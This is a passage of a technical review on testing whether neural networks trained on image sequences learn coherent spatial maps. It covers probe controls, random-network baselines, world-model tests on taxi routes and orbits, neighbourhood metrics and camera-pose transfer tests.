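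The reply makes a convincing but limited case, and it gives up the paper's boldest claim, "superfluousness", which is about what cells do in a brain. A null hypothesis can only show that a kind of evidence is weak. The third reviewer's most important point also applies to artificial networks: having a control isn't enough, and one has to check whether the observations are any better than the control. The laboratory results therefore show that anyone who claims a next-image predictor has learned a map should report how a random network does in the same place. They don't show that such predictors are no better than random networks.

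### Where place-like and grid-like units can come from

Wang and colleagues, in *Time Makes Space*, give a geometric reason why units respond to one patch of floor. As an agent moves, its sensory input traces a curved surface in the space of all possible inputs. A typical unit is active only on one side of a flat boundary in that space. If the boundary cuts off a piece of the surface, the unit is active in the corresponding places, which usually form a patch.

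The place fields of untrained units are easy to calculate in a ring-shaped corridor. Let the input at angle θ be the pair (cos θ, sin θ). A unit with any weights w₁ and w₂ computes the sum w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ = r cos(θ − φ), where r and φ depend only on the weights. If the unit is inactive until the sum exceeds 0.8r, it is active only within 37° of φ. Every choice of weights therefore gives one place field covering about a fifth of the ring, and random weights scatter these fields around the ring.

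In Wang and colleagues' model, training turns the boundaries so that they cut the surface usefully. The ring example suggests that much place-like activity can appear before any training, as Luo and colleagues found in their laboratory. Place-like units alone are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a map.

Grid-like units look like stronger evidence, because a regular triangular pattern seems less likely to arise by accident. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports such units in several networks, including one without memory that received single images of an empty square room. That network was trained to output the agent's true position, expressed as the activity of 256 simulated place cells, so it did not learn from images alone.

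The patterns also depended on the training settings. In a network that added up movements, triangular grids appeared only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each weight update. With a higher learning rate, the grids became square. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the room, no clear grid appeared, even though the training error was very low.

Li and colleagues also describe grid-like behaviour in a network with a non-spatial task. They first used an algorithm called t-SNE to arrange images on a flat plane with similar images close together, using handwritten digits in one test and photographs of objects in another. The network then learned to output each image's position on that plane, again as the activity of 256 place cells, so grid-like behaviour is less surprising here than it would be in ordinary image recognition. Some of the network's units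 were active at separate spots on the plane, but the spots did not form triangular grids.

This result suggests that the output code strongly influences the patterns inside a network. It doesn't show that non-spatial training produces grid cells, because the task has the form of localisation, with a two-dimensional position as the answer. A study that finds grid-like units after training with simulated place cells needs to rule out the output code as their cause before attributing them to the images.

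### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe is a trained model too, and a powerful one can learn much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this, using the language model ELMo. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of those tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

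A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, which tests pure memorisation, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did.

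The comparison can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to recognise.

A similar control task works for position. One assigns each location in a room a random false location and uses it to label every view from there. If the probe's training and test sets share locations, a large probe can memorise which false label goes with each location's views, just as it can memorise a word's tag. Splitting the data by location prevents this, because the false labels in the training set then carry no information about those in the test set, and a probe of any size should do no better than chance. Although the split removes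 the memorisation that the control task was designed to measure, the task is still useful for checking that no information has leaked between the sets.

The way one shuffles the labels affects what a control can detect. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task that assigns random labels to inputs. If every frame gets its own random label, even a probe that memorises places can't predict the labels of new frames, so it passes the control easily. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a better method for sequences, swapping labels between whole sequences. For an agent in a room, this would mean pairing the images from one walk with the positions from another. The false positions would still change gradually, so the control would reveal a probe that scores well only because activations and positions both drift slowly.

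Another recent practice is to vary the probe's size. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, compares probes of increasing width on true and shuffled labels. If the score on true labels rises with width and the score on shuffled labels doesn't, the wider probe is reading information that the smaller one missed. The same comparison is needed with a random network, because a wider probe can raise the random network's score more than the trained network's. In *RigidBench*, a non-linear probe narrowed the gap between trained and random video networks, especially for position.

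*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task with random labels is due entirely to the probe. The representation also helps, by making each word easy to recognise. The paper tested a method that had seemed highly selective by other measures, and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. A latent state that encodes every view distinctly would also help a probe succeed on the control task, so low selectivity would be weak evidence against it.

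*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that follow a simple rule take fewer bits than labels that have to be memorised, so the measure reflects the effort of extracting the labels as well as the final accuracy. Under either measure, a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns language models that have trained on test questions, points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the information isn't linearly readable at the chosen layer.

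### Six baselines and what they rule out

A claim that next-image prediction has taught a network where things are can be compared with six baselines, each of which removes one more alternative explanation:

| Baseline | What a clearly lower error than the baseline shows |
|---|---|
| Always guess the centre | the latent state contains information about position |
| The same probe on raw pixels | the network makes position easier to read than the images do |
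| The same network with random weights | training contributed |
| A trained network that receives one image | information beyond the current image contributed |
| The same network trained on shuffled sequences | the order of the images contributed |
| A sequence autoencoder | predicting contributed more than storing the same images would |

The comparisons are fair only if the raw-pixel probe and the random network receive the same images as the network under test, including all ten if a predictor receives ten. This matters most in places that look alike. If the agent walks clockwise round the ring, a random network that also receives the previous image will almost certainly have different activations in the two red rooms, so a probe can tell them apart. In this test, the random network would beat a fully trained one that receives only the current image. The order of the table is therefore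 only a rough guide to difficulty, and the random-weights baseline is still needed even when a network beats a single-image network, which is the comparison Gornet and Thomson rely on in Minecraft.

A result from another field shows how much an untrained baseline can change a conclusion. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. The probes predicted how drug-like a molecule is with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained one, and they predicted molecular size and weight slightly better from the untrained network. The apparent chemical knowledge came from the architecture and the input format.

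The other result is closer to next-image prediction. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) trained recurrent networks to model a game with a flying bird, and probed them for quantities such as the bird's height and speed. These quantities were no easier to read from a network trained on the game alone than from an untrained one, so one can't assume that a trained predictor will do better than random weights. Adding a linear probe's error to the training objective did make them easier to read, including quantities that the added probe did not cover.

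The shuffled baseline is a second network trained on the same images in scrambled order, with the current image kept last so that the probe has the same position to find. *Spontaneous Spatial Cognition Emerges during Egocentric Video Viewing through Non-invasive BCI* (2025) reports a version of this test with people. Volunteers watched first-person videos while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity, and a decoder estimated the camera pose from the recordings. The decoder was significantly more accurate when the frames were in order. The researchers attribute this to spatial understanding, but the camera pose changes slowly in an ordered video, and the recorded signals may too. That could help the decoder even if the brain activity reflected no sense of place. Exchanging the pose labels between whole recordings would test for this.

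A network can also recognise a place without using the order of the images. For a clockwise walker in the ring, the last three images before leaving room 1 are blue, yellow and red, and before leaving room 3 they are red, green and red. The colours identify the room regardless of their order. A predictor that does no better than its shuffled counterpart may still have a good place code, but the code could come from collecting recent views, as von Ebers suspects of the Minecraft network.

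The sequence autoencoder, which the Minecraft study did not include, is the strictest of the six controls because it can use both the images and their order but is not trained to predict. Comparing its units with the predictor's is also useful, since the autoencoder of Wang and colleagues developed place-like units too. Even if a probe can estimate position equally accurately from both networks, prediction may have arranged the positions differently, which the probe's error alone cannot show.

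## Good predictions, distances and revisits as evidence of one coherent map

A probe can find position in a network's latent states even if those states don't form a single map. Accurate predictions don't prove that they do either, because most of what the network must predict in the next image has little to do with layout.

### What next-image accuracy measures

Suppose the agent in the five-room ring receives 100 images in each room before it goes through a doorway. A program that repeats the last image is right 99 times out of 100, although it contains no information about the rooms. A network that has learned the ring can do better only on the one image in 100 that follows a doorway, so an average over all images barely shows the difference. A better test scores the doorway images separately, or scores predictions far enough ahead that the agent will have changed rooms, and compares the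 result with that of the program that repeats the last image.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give an extreme example of a program that almost always makes valid moves in a game without having learned any of its rules. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is valid unless the column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has recovered the rules if its possible next moves are exactly right in every situation.

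Visual models show a similar gap. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) reports that, on the World-in-World benchmark, how faithfully a model responds to an agent's actions predicts task success far better than pixel-level accuracy does.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested for a map more directly, using taxi journeys instead of images. Each journey was a list of symbols giving a starting point, a destination, and then compass directions such as N or SW. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next direction on three kinds of route between real pickup and drop-off points: shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with slightly altered street lengths, and random walks.

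Their two tests build on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state, such as "yellow, red" and "blue, yellow, red" for a clockwise walker in the ring. The distinction test checks whether a model allows different continuations after histories that end in different states, using continuations long enough to reveal the difference.

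A model can pass the distinction test and fail the compression test by giving every history its own code, or do the reverse by giving every history the same code.

For the taxis, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. Distinction recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also uses to tell two states apart. The results were:

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Intersections found by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
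|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| None (random weights) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best of the three trained models treated histories alike in only about half the cases where it should have, even though all three appear to have learned the city when judged by the first two columns alone.

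Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. Their program kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

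The models also performed poorly on detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three-quarters of its turns with random legal ones, but only 51% of the time when they instead used the legal turns it had rated least likely.

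### A faithful map behind incoherent routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's latent states and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the states at each intersection over many rides, then assigned states from new rides to the nearest average. This identified the correct intersection 99.7% of the time, so different routes to an intersection do lead to similar latent states.

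The codes also reflect the city's layout. A linear read-out recovered the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988 for both. On a network with random weights, the R² was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. Other probes predicted which intersection each legal move would lead to. They were right 89.2% of the time at held-out intersections, compared with 0.03% with shuffled answers.

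Beckmann and colleagues found that the routes implied such a strange city because the model sometimes loses track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can take over and lead to an illegal turn. This happened mostly on rides unlike those in training. The test journeys had a median length of 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal made up 5.4% of test states but accounted for 57.4% of the rides that left the street network.

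This also weakens the control with random errors, which spread the errors evenly. The model's errors cluster in particular conditions, and clustered errors could distort a reconstructed map differently.

The compression scores have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same intersection with the same destination. Both histories decoded to the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. They then moved the destination farther away without changing the routes taken so far. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both histories still decoded correctly in 99.8% of cases. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection throughout the test, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

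A low compression score therefore shows that a model's predictions are inconsistent, which matters when the model is used for directions, but not that the model lacks a map. The reply is much stronger for the random-walk model than for the others. In the models trained on shortest paths and altered shortest paths, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively, could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy, so the original verdict looks sounder for those two models.

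The test's threshold is another weakness. A continuation counts as possible if the model gives each step a probability above 1%, so a step with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other counts as a disagreement. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that uses adversarial sequences and needs no threshold. It also warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a model's internal world is sound.

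### Training for consistency

A different training objective might do more than ordinary prediction to make a network merge equivalent histories. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the random-walk taxi routes to predict its own next latent state as well as the next turn. A small additional network predicted the next latent state from only the current one and the next turn, so the current latent state had to contain whatever was needed to continue the route.

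Teoh and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary transformer and two that predicted several turns ahead. All four always chose a legal next turn, but their compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71, with the highest score going to the model trained with the new objective. The ordinary transformer scored 0.65, above the 0.50 in the original study, perhaps because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one. With random detours at 75% of turns, 95% of routes were valid for the model trained with the new objective, compared with 85% for the ordinary transformer.

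Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model fully meets their objective, its latent state is sufficient for predicting everything that follows. This doesn't guarantee one code per place, because a complete record of the journey would also be sufficient. The higher compression score is an experimental result that doesn't follow from the proof.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) shows why similar codes for the same place aren't enough to establish a coherent map. Its strongest variant learned from shortest-path routes to predict up to eight turns ahead. For two routes to the same intersection with the same destination, the average cosine similarity between latent states was 0.851, up from 0.693 with ordinary training. But compression only rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and distinction precision (the share of the model's distinctions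 that are correct) fell from 0.357 to 0.285. Codes for the same place can become more alike because all codes do, so a revisit test must also report the similarity between codes for different places.

### An accurate model of orbits with a poor map

A transformer can likewise predict planetary orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity, as Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan found in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They repeatedly fitted the trained model to small artificial data sets that obeyed the rules they were testing for, and examined how it extrapolated. One could test a navigating network in the same way, by fitting it to arbitrary labels for a few rooms on one visit and checking whether it gives those rooms the same labels on later visits.

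In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the model's internal map of space. This study didn't use images either; the model received the planet's x and y coordinates, each divided into 7,000 bins. Each bin started with its own random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those of distant bins. Training on 20 billion symbols only partly corrected this. The best linear read-out of the bins' positions had an R² of about 0.86, which corresponds to a typical error of 37% of a standard deviation. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds.

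Liu and colleagues studied how such a map forms in a simpler task, predicting waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training symbols, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. When the model used continuous coordinates instead of bins, its prediction errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training largely solved this.

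The model still hadn't learned Newton's account of orbits. When it received the last 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The model with 100 positions made better long-range predictions, so choosing a model by its accuracy would have selected the one with the poorer representation of force.

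Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, because a network can predict well while its code for position is badly distorted at small scales. The same problem can arise in a network that learns from camera images, but their fix doesn't apply there, because it gives the network continuous coordinates, which are the map it is supposed to learn.

### Measuring distances and neighbourhoods

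One can check a latent space for such distortion by comparing its distances with those in the real place. The simplest measure is the correlation r between latent and real distances over many pairs of points. The correlation is 1 if latent distance increases linearly with real distance, and close to 0 if the two have no linear relation.

Other measures use only each point's k nearest neighbours. Trustworthiness falls when the latent space contains false neighbours, which are close in the code but not in the place. Continuity falls when true neighbours are far apart in the code. For n points,

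T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ (rank − k),

where the sum covers all the false neighbours, and "rank" is a false neighbour's place in the true order of distance. Continuity uses the same formula for the missing true neighbours, with their rank in the latent order.

As an example, take five places along a corridor. A and E look alike, and a network gives them nearly the same code.

| Place | Position | Latent code | Nearest in the corridor | Nearest in the code |
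|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 0 | B | E |
| B | 1 m | 1 | A | E |
| C | 3 m | 3 | B | B |
| D | 7 m | 7 | C | C |
| E | 12 m | 0.4 | D | A |

With n = 5 and k = 1, the factor in front of the sum is 1/15. A, B and E each have a false neighbour that is actually the farthest of the other four places, so each adds 4 − 1 = 3, and trustworthiness is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. Continuity uses the missing neighbours' ranks in the code, where B is second nearest to A, A is second nearest to B, and D is fourth nearest to E. These add 1, 1 and 3, so continuity is 1 − 5/15 ≈ 0.67.

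The local continuity measure (LCMC) is the share of neighbours that the two spaces have in common, minus the share expected by chance. Here it is 2/5 − 1/4 = 0.15. Trustworthiness is not corrected for chance. A random code would have an average trustworthiness of 0.5 in this example, and close to 0.5 for any large set of points with small k, so a value of 0.4 is worse than chance.

The correlation over all ten pairs is −0.20. Without E, it would be exactly 1, so a test that left E out would miss the fault.

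Correlation can also disagree with the neighbourhood measures, trustworthiness and continuity, which depend only on the order of distances. If latent distance followed the logarithmic curve from the Minecraft study exactly, both measures would be 1, even though the code compresses large distances. A high correlation can come mostly from pairs that are far apart, even when close neighbours are poorly ordered.

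Yu and colleagues applied these measures to camera images. They took the harmonic mean of trustworthiness and continuity (0.5 in the corridor example). Adding the movement constraint raised this mean by 2.9% in the world with identical rooms, 9.4% in the changing indoor space and 9.3% in the forest world. LCMC rose by 6.9%, 32.3% and 31.5% in the same three worlds. Both gains were smallest in the world with identical rooms, where a map would be most useful.

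They say that the measures assess whether the code preserves the layout of the place, but they compare the code with an "input space" without making clear whether this means true positions or images. If it means true positions, a high score is evidence of a map, but if it means images, a high score shows only that similar views have similar codes.

### The overlapping-window trap

A network that has learned nothing about space can score high on all these measures. Suppose a network's latent state is the average of the codes for the last ten images it received. Each code is a random high-dimensional vector of typical length L, unrelated to where the agent was or what it saw.

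Two latent states that are m steps apart have 10 − m images in common. These cancel when one subtracts one state from the other, leaving m random codes on each side. For m up to 10, the distance between the states is therefore about

L · √(2m) / 10.

The latent distance is 0.14L after one step, 0.32L after five and 0.45L after ten, and then stays the same. If the agent walks straight ahead at constant speed, the real distance also grows with the number of steps. Over gaps of one to ten steps, the correlation between latent and real distance is about 0.99.

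Gornet and Thomson compared moments up to 100 images apart and fitted a logarithmic curve. If all gaps from 1 to 100 are equally common, the random codes have a correlation of about 0.75 with such a curve. The Minecraft network had 0.827. The calculation doesn't explain that result, because the network's attention module doesn't simply average images and its agent didn't always walk straight. But it makes 0.827 much weaker evidence than a comparison with zero would suggest. The autoencoder received one image at a time, so it had no help from overlap, which could account for part of the difference between the two networks' results.

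Yu and colleagues' network also receives ten images at a time, and their formulas don't exclude pairs from neighbouring moments. Many of a latent state's nearest neighbours may therefore be the states just before and after it.

A test can rule out overlapping inputs by comparing moments that are close in space but far apart in time, with no input images in common. If the network has a longer memory, the moments should come from separate walks, with the memory cleared in between. The test also needs pairs of moments from different places, including some that look alike and some that don't. If the latent distance is small for the nearby pairs and large for both kinds of pairs from different places, overlap and visual similarity can't explain the result. The test is stricter if the agent returns facing the other way, because the view then changes while the place stays the same.

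### Returning to the same place

Revisits can distinguish a map from two simpler things a network might learn, a memory of image sequences and a code for visual similarity:

| Test | One coherent map | Memory of sequences | Image-similarity code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a place by two routes | same code | different codes while the routes are still in memory | same code if the view is the same |
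| Walk once round a loop | code returns to its starting value | code returns only if all the remembered images repeat | code returns because the view repeats |
| Pass through look-alike places | different codes | different codes if the remembered images differ | same code |
| Open a shortcut | predicts the familiar room beyond the new door | has no stored sequence to continue | predicts what usually follows a similar view |
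| Add a wall | expects the way to be blocked from both sides | changes only on routes that met the wall | changes only where the wall is in view |

No single test in the table is enough to show that a network has learned one coherent map, because a code based on image similarity can pass the first two and a memory of sequences can pass the third. Only a map gives a place the same code whichever route leads there and also gives different codes to different places that look alike.

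In the ring, an agent can enter the blue room clockwise from the second red room or anticlockwise from the yellow one. When it arrives, the network's recent images differ between the two routes. But if the network's window is ten images long and the agent stands still, facing the same way in both cases, the inputs are identical ten images later. The network then produces the same code for both routes whatever its weights are, so the comparison has to take place soon after the agent enters.

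The codes don't have to match perfectly at that point. Some hippocampal neurons, known as splitter cells, fire differently in the same place depending on the animal's route. Raju and colleagues say their sequence-learning model explains these cells, among other findings, and suggest that interpreting sequential responses as places on a Euclidean map may itself create apparent anomalies. A useful test is whether changing the route alters the code less than moving to a neighbouring place does.

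Testing a network with new shortcuts or walls requires that it can remember the change. If its weights are frozen and it receives only ten images at a time, it loses all trace of a new wall once the wall has been out of view for ten images. A failure would then be due to its limited memory, not the absence of a map. The taxi detours are a related test because they force a model onto routes it wouldn't have chosen, but they leave the streets unchanged.

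Discrete codes make revisits easier to check, because two visits either produce the same code or they don't. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* describes a transformer that must pass its history of observations and actions through such codes. The researchers turned the codes into a graph and gave it to a separate planning program, which could find shortest paths. A new route between places seen on different walks works only if the graph joins those walks correctly, so success is good evidence of coherence. However, the planner, not the network, uses the map, and the network receives actions as well as observations.

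### Detecting a ring

A network that has learned a ring should have latent states that form a closed loop. Plotting them in two dimensions can create a false loop or hide a real one, so persistent homology is used to look for loops in the full space. It connects all points closer together than some threshold, fills in every triangle these connections form, and gradually raises the threshold. A loop that appears at a low threshold and isn't filled in until a much higher one is unlikely to be noise.

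The start of the report gave two ways to code the five rooms. If the codes are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours connect at a distance threshold of 1.18 and form a loop, which fills in at 1.90. If the codes are (1,0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0,0) and so on, every pair connects at 1.41, so no loop ever appears.

*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) uses the method on a network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The loop in the network's activations lasted much longer than loops in random clouds of points. The researchers also checked that positions around the loop matched the correct labels, which homology alone cannot show.

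*Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026) applies it to networks that track their position by adding up movements. The researchers looked for a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which is the shape associated with regular grid-like activity. A flat room can thus have a doughnut-shaped code, so the latent space need not have the same shape as the place.

That analysis starts from each unit's activity at each location, which would make a revisit test unreliable. If a code shifts slightly on every lap of a ring, averaging the laps can make an open spiral look like a closed loop. A test for loop closure therefore has to use individual visits.

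No published study seems to have used persistent homology on a network trained only on images from a walk. In the five-room ring, one would have to find a loop and also check that all five rooms lie on it in the right order. A loop alone wouldn't be enough because, if the colours blend gradually at the doorways, a code that merges the two red rooms still contains a loop from red to blue to yellow and back to red.

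## Whether the network uses its coordinates: transfer and intervention tests

A network could have latent states that form a perfect ring, with all five rooms in order, and still not use them to predict the next image. Suppose two of its units both equal the agent's position, but the part of the network that draws the image takes input only from unit 2. A probe can read position perfectly from either unit, and because the two always have the same value, recordings can't show which one the network uses. To find out, one has to intervene by changing each unit separately. Only the change to unit 2 will affect the image.

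If a decoder computes the image as Gz, where G is a matrix and z is the latent state, then adding a vector δ to z changes the image by Gδ, which is zero when δ lies in the null space of G. A probe can find such a direction because it is trained to find directions that vary with position, whether or not they affect the image.

### Networks that infer their own camera poses

The largest experiments of this kind come from novel view synthesis, the task of drawing a scene from a viewpoint where nobody took a photograph. Most systems need the camera pose of every training image. *RUST* (Sajjadi, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) and *RayZer* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead train networks to infer the poses.

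These networks have three parts. A pose encoder computes a latent pose Z for each image. A scene encoder turns some of the images, called context images, into a description S of the scene. A renderer then draws a target image from S and the target's latent pose, and training reduces the difference between the drawing and the real image.

The pose encoder has to receive the target image, since nothing else indicates which view to draw. The latent pose can therefore carry information about the target that is unrelated to the camera. RUST's pose encoder receives only half of the target image and compresses it into eight numbers. RayZer uses the whole image but must express each pose as a rotation and a shift in three dimensions.

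RUST succeeded by the usual standards of probing. Sajjadi and colleagues trained a read-out on the latent poses and the scene description, and on computer-generated scenes the read-out recovered relative camera positions with an R² of 0.999.

### True Pose Similarity

Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis Is Transferable*, set a stricter standard. A latent pose counts as a camera pose only if it produces the same camera movement in a different scene. Suppose videos A and B show different places but share the same camera path. One infers the latent poses Z(A) from the first video and the scene description S(B) from the second. The renderer should then satisfy

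render(S(B), Z(A)) ≈ the real target images of B.

Two real videos hardly ever share a camera path, so there is usually no correct image for comparison. Mitchel and colleagues therefore compare the camera paths, using a measure they call True Pose Similarity:

TPS = d(oracle(A), oracle(render(S(B), Z(A)))).

The oracle is a separate program that estimates camera poses from images, in this case VGGT, the network mentioned earlier. The function d measures how well two paths agree, for example by the share of movements whose directions differ by less than 20°. It can also compare rotations, or combine rotation and direction in one score. These measures don't depend on the distance travelled, which images alone don't determine.

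A renderer could get a perfect TPS by ignoring scene B and redrawing the frames of video A. Mitchel and colleagues point this out and add the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. But if one pools the images from a whole dataset, as is usual for FID, it can miss this failure too, because the redrawn frames would be realistic images from the same dataset, with statistics similar to those of the real images.

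Looking at the generated images is a better safeguard because one can see which scene they show. Mitchel and colleagues also ran a test with known correct images. They made two versions of one video by hiding different parts of it, then used the latent poses from each version to generate the other. Pixel accuracy (PSNR, where higher is better) was 22.7 to 26.1 decibels across four datasets, close to the 23.2 to 26.5 decibels for ordinary reconstruction. A simulator would allow the full test, since one could move a virtual camera along the same path through two different rooms.

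The choice of oracle also matters. On every dataset, COLMAP, a standard program that matches points between images, could estimate a camera path for at most 59.1% of the transferred videos from Mitchel and colleagues' network and 16.1% of those from RayZer. VGGT handles blurred or distorted images much better, but because it is a trained model, it might return a typical camera path even when a video is too garbled to determine one.

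### How a latent pose can cheat

Mitchel and colleagues identify two ways a network can reconstruct its target without learning a transferable pose. One is to interpolate between context images. Suppose a camera moves along a corridor, with context images at 0 and 4 metres and the target at 1 metre. The latent "pose" could mean "a quarter of the way from the first context image to the second". In another corridor with context images at 0 and 12 metres, the same latent pose would place the camera at 3 metres. If the second context image were behind the first, the camera would move backwards.

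A probe could still read position from such a code if context images usually had similar spacing. It might also read the true displacement from a part of the latent pose that the renderer ignores.

Mitchel and colleagues start training their network, XFactor, with one context image and one target, so that the renderer can't interpolate between context images and must predict what the scene looks like after the camera moves.

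The other way to cheat is to smuggle the target's pixels through the latent pose. A rotation and a shift take six numbers, while XFactor's latent pose has 256, which leaves plenty of room for a rough copy of the picture. The remedy makes transfer part of the training:

1. Take two frames, I₁ and I₂, from a real video and divide the picture area into quadrants.
2. Make one pair of frames that shows two of the quadrants and another pair that shows the other two. Change the colours and blur the frames as well.
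3. Compute the latent pose from the first pair.
4. Give the renderer the first frame of the second pair and this latent pose, and train it to draw the second frame of the second pair.

Both pairs have the same camera movement but share few pixels, so copying the first pair's target helps little. Training leaves the frames unmasked in 5% of cases. Mitchel and colleagues then train the network further with several context images, still using masks and computing each pose from two frames at a time.

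### Readable poses that do not transfer

Mitchel and colleagues trained XFactor and their own versions of RayZer and RUST on the same four collections of real videos. For each collection they drew 4,000 pairs of videos and transferred the poses of five frames from one to the other. They also trained probes to predict the oracle's camera poses from the latent ones. The table gives the percentage of movement directions within 20° of the correct one:

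| Videos | XFactor: transfer / probe | RayZer: transfer / probe | RUST: transfer / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE10K | 83.5 / 87.5 | 20.3 / 78.6 | 32.1 / 72.8 |
| DL3DV | 87.9 / 96.1 | 24.4 / 85.0 | 31.8 / 78.6 |
| MVImgNet | 89.4 / 98.4 | 22.1 / 97.5 | 27.6 / 93.1 |
| CO3Dv2 | 60.9 / 82.9 | 16.0 / 73.3 | 22.2 / 68.4 |

On MVImgNet, the probe results for RayZer and XFactor differ by less than one percentage point, but their transfer results differ by 67 points. From the probe results alone, one would conclude that the two networks had learned camera movement about equally well.

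RayZer's renderer does use its latent poses, because it has no other information about which view to draw. The poses fail to transfer because the same latent pose produces different movements in different scenes. A transfer test therefore checks whether a latent pose has a consistent effect, not just whether the network uses it.

The rotation results are less informative, probably because the cameras in the RE10K videos turn so little that almost any guess about rotation is nearly right. RayZer's transferred rotations were within 20° in 85.5% of cases. When Mitchel and colleagues trained a pose encoder with VICReg, a method that involves no rendering, a probe got 99.2% of rotations within 20° on the same videos but only 2.6% of directions.

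Mitchel and colleagues say that RayZer and RUST "completely fail" the transfer test, but both did better than random guessing, which would put a direction in three dimensions within 20° of the correct one only 3% of the time. Real cameras favour some directions, however, which may explain part of the agreement. Comparing the paths of unrelated videos would give a more realistic baseline, but the paper doesn't report one.

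The result for RUST also calls for caution because the version in this comparison had a latent pose of 256 numbers instead of eight and represented the scene differently. Sajjadi and colleagues had found that latent poses of 64 or 768 numbers were harder to control. RayZer's code was also unavailable, but the original researchers confirmed that the reimplementation was faithful.

### What makes a pose transfer

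Comparing variants of one network is more informative than comparing three systems that differ in many ways. Mitchel and colleagues changed one part of the two-frame XFactor at a time. These are the results on DL3DV, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines rotation and direction errors up to 20°:

| Version | Transfer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| XFactor with two frames | 44.8 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary reconstruction instead of transfer training | 39.4 | 51.2 |
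| Ordinary reconstruction, poses in standard geometric form | 26.4 | 56.3 |
| Transfer training, extra context image for the renderer | 25.1 | 47.4 |
| Transfer training, extra context image for renderer and pose encoder | 6.3 | 58.1 |

The number of context images matters most. Adding a context image for both the renderer and the pose encoder almost eliminated transfer but hardly changed the probe score, even though the training objective rewarded transfer. Without transfer training, a network with one context image still did fairly well, so most of the benefit seems to come from preventing interpolation.

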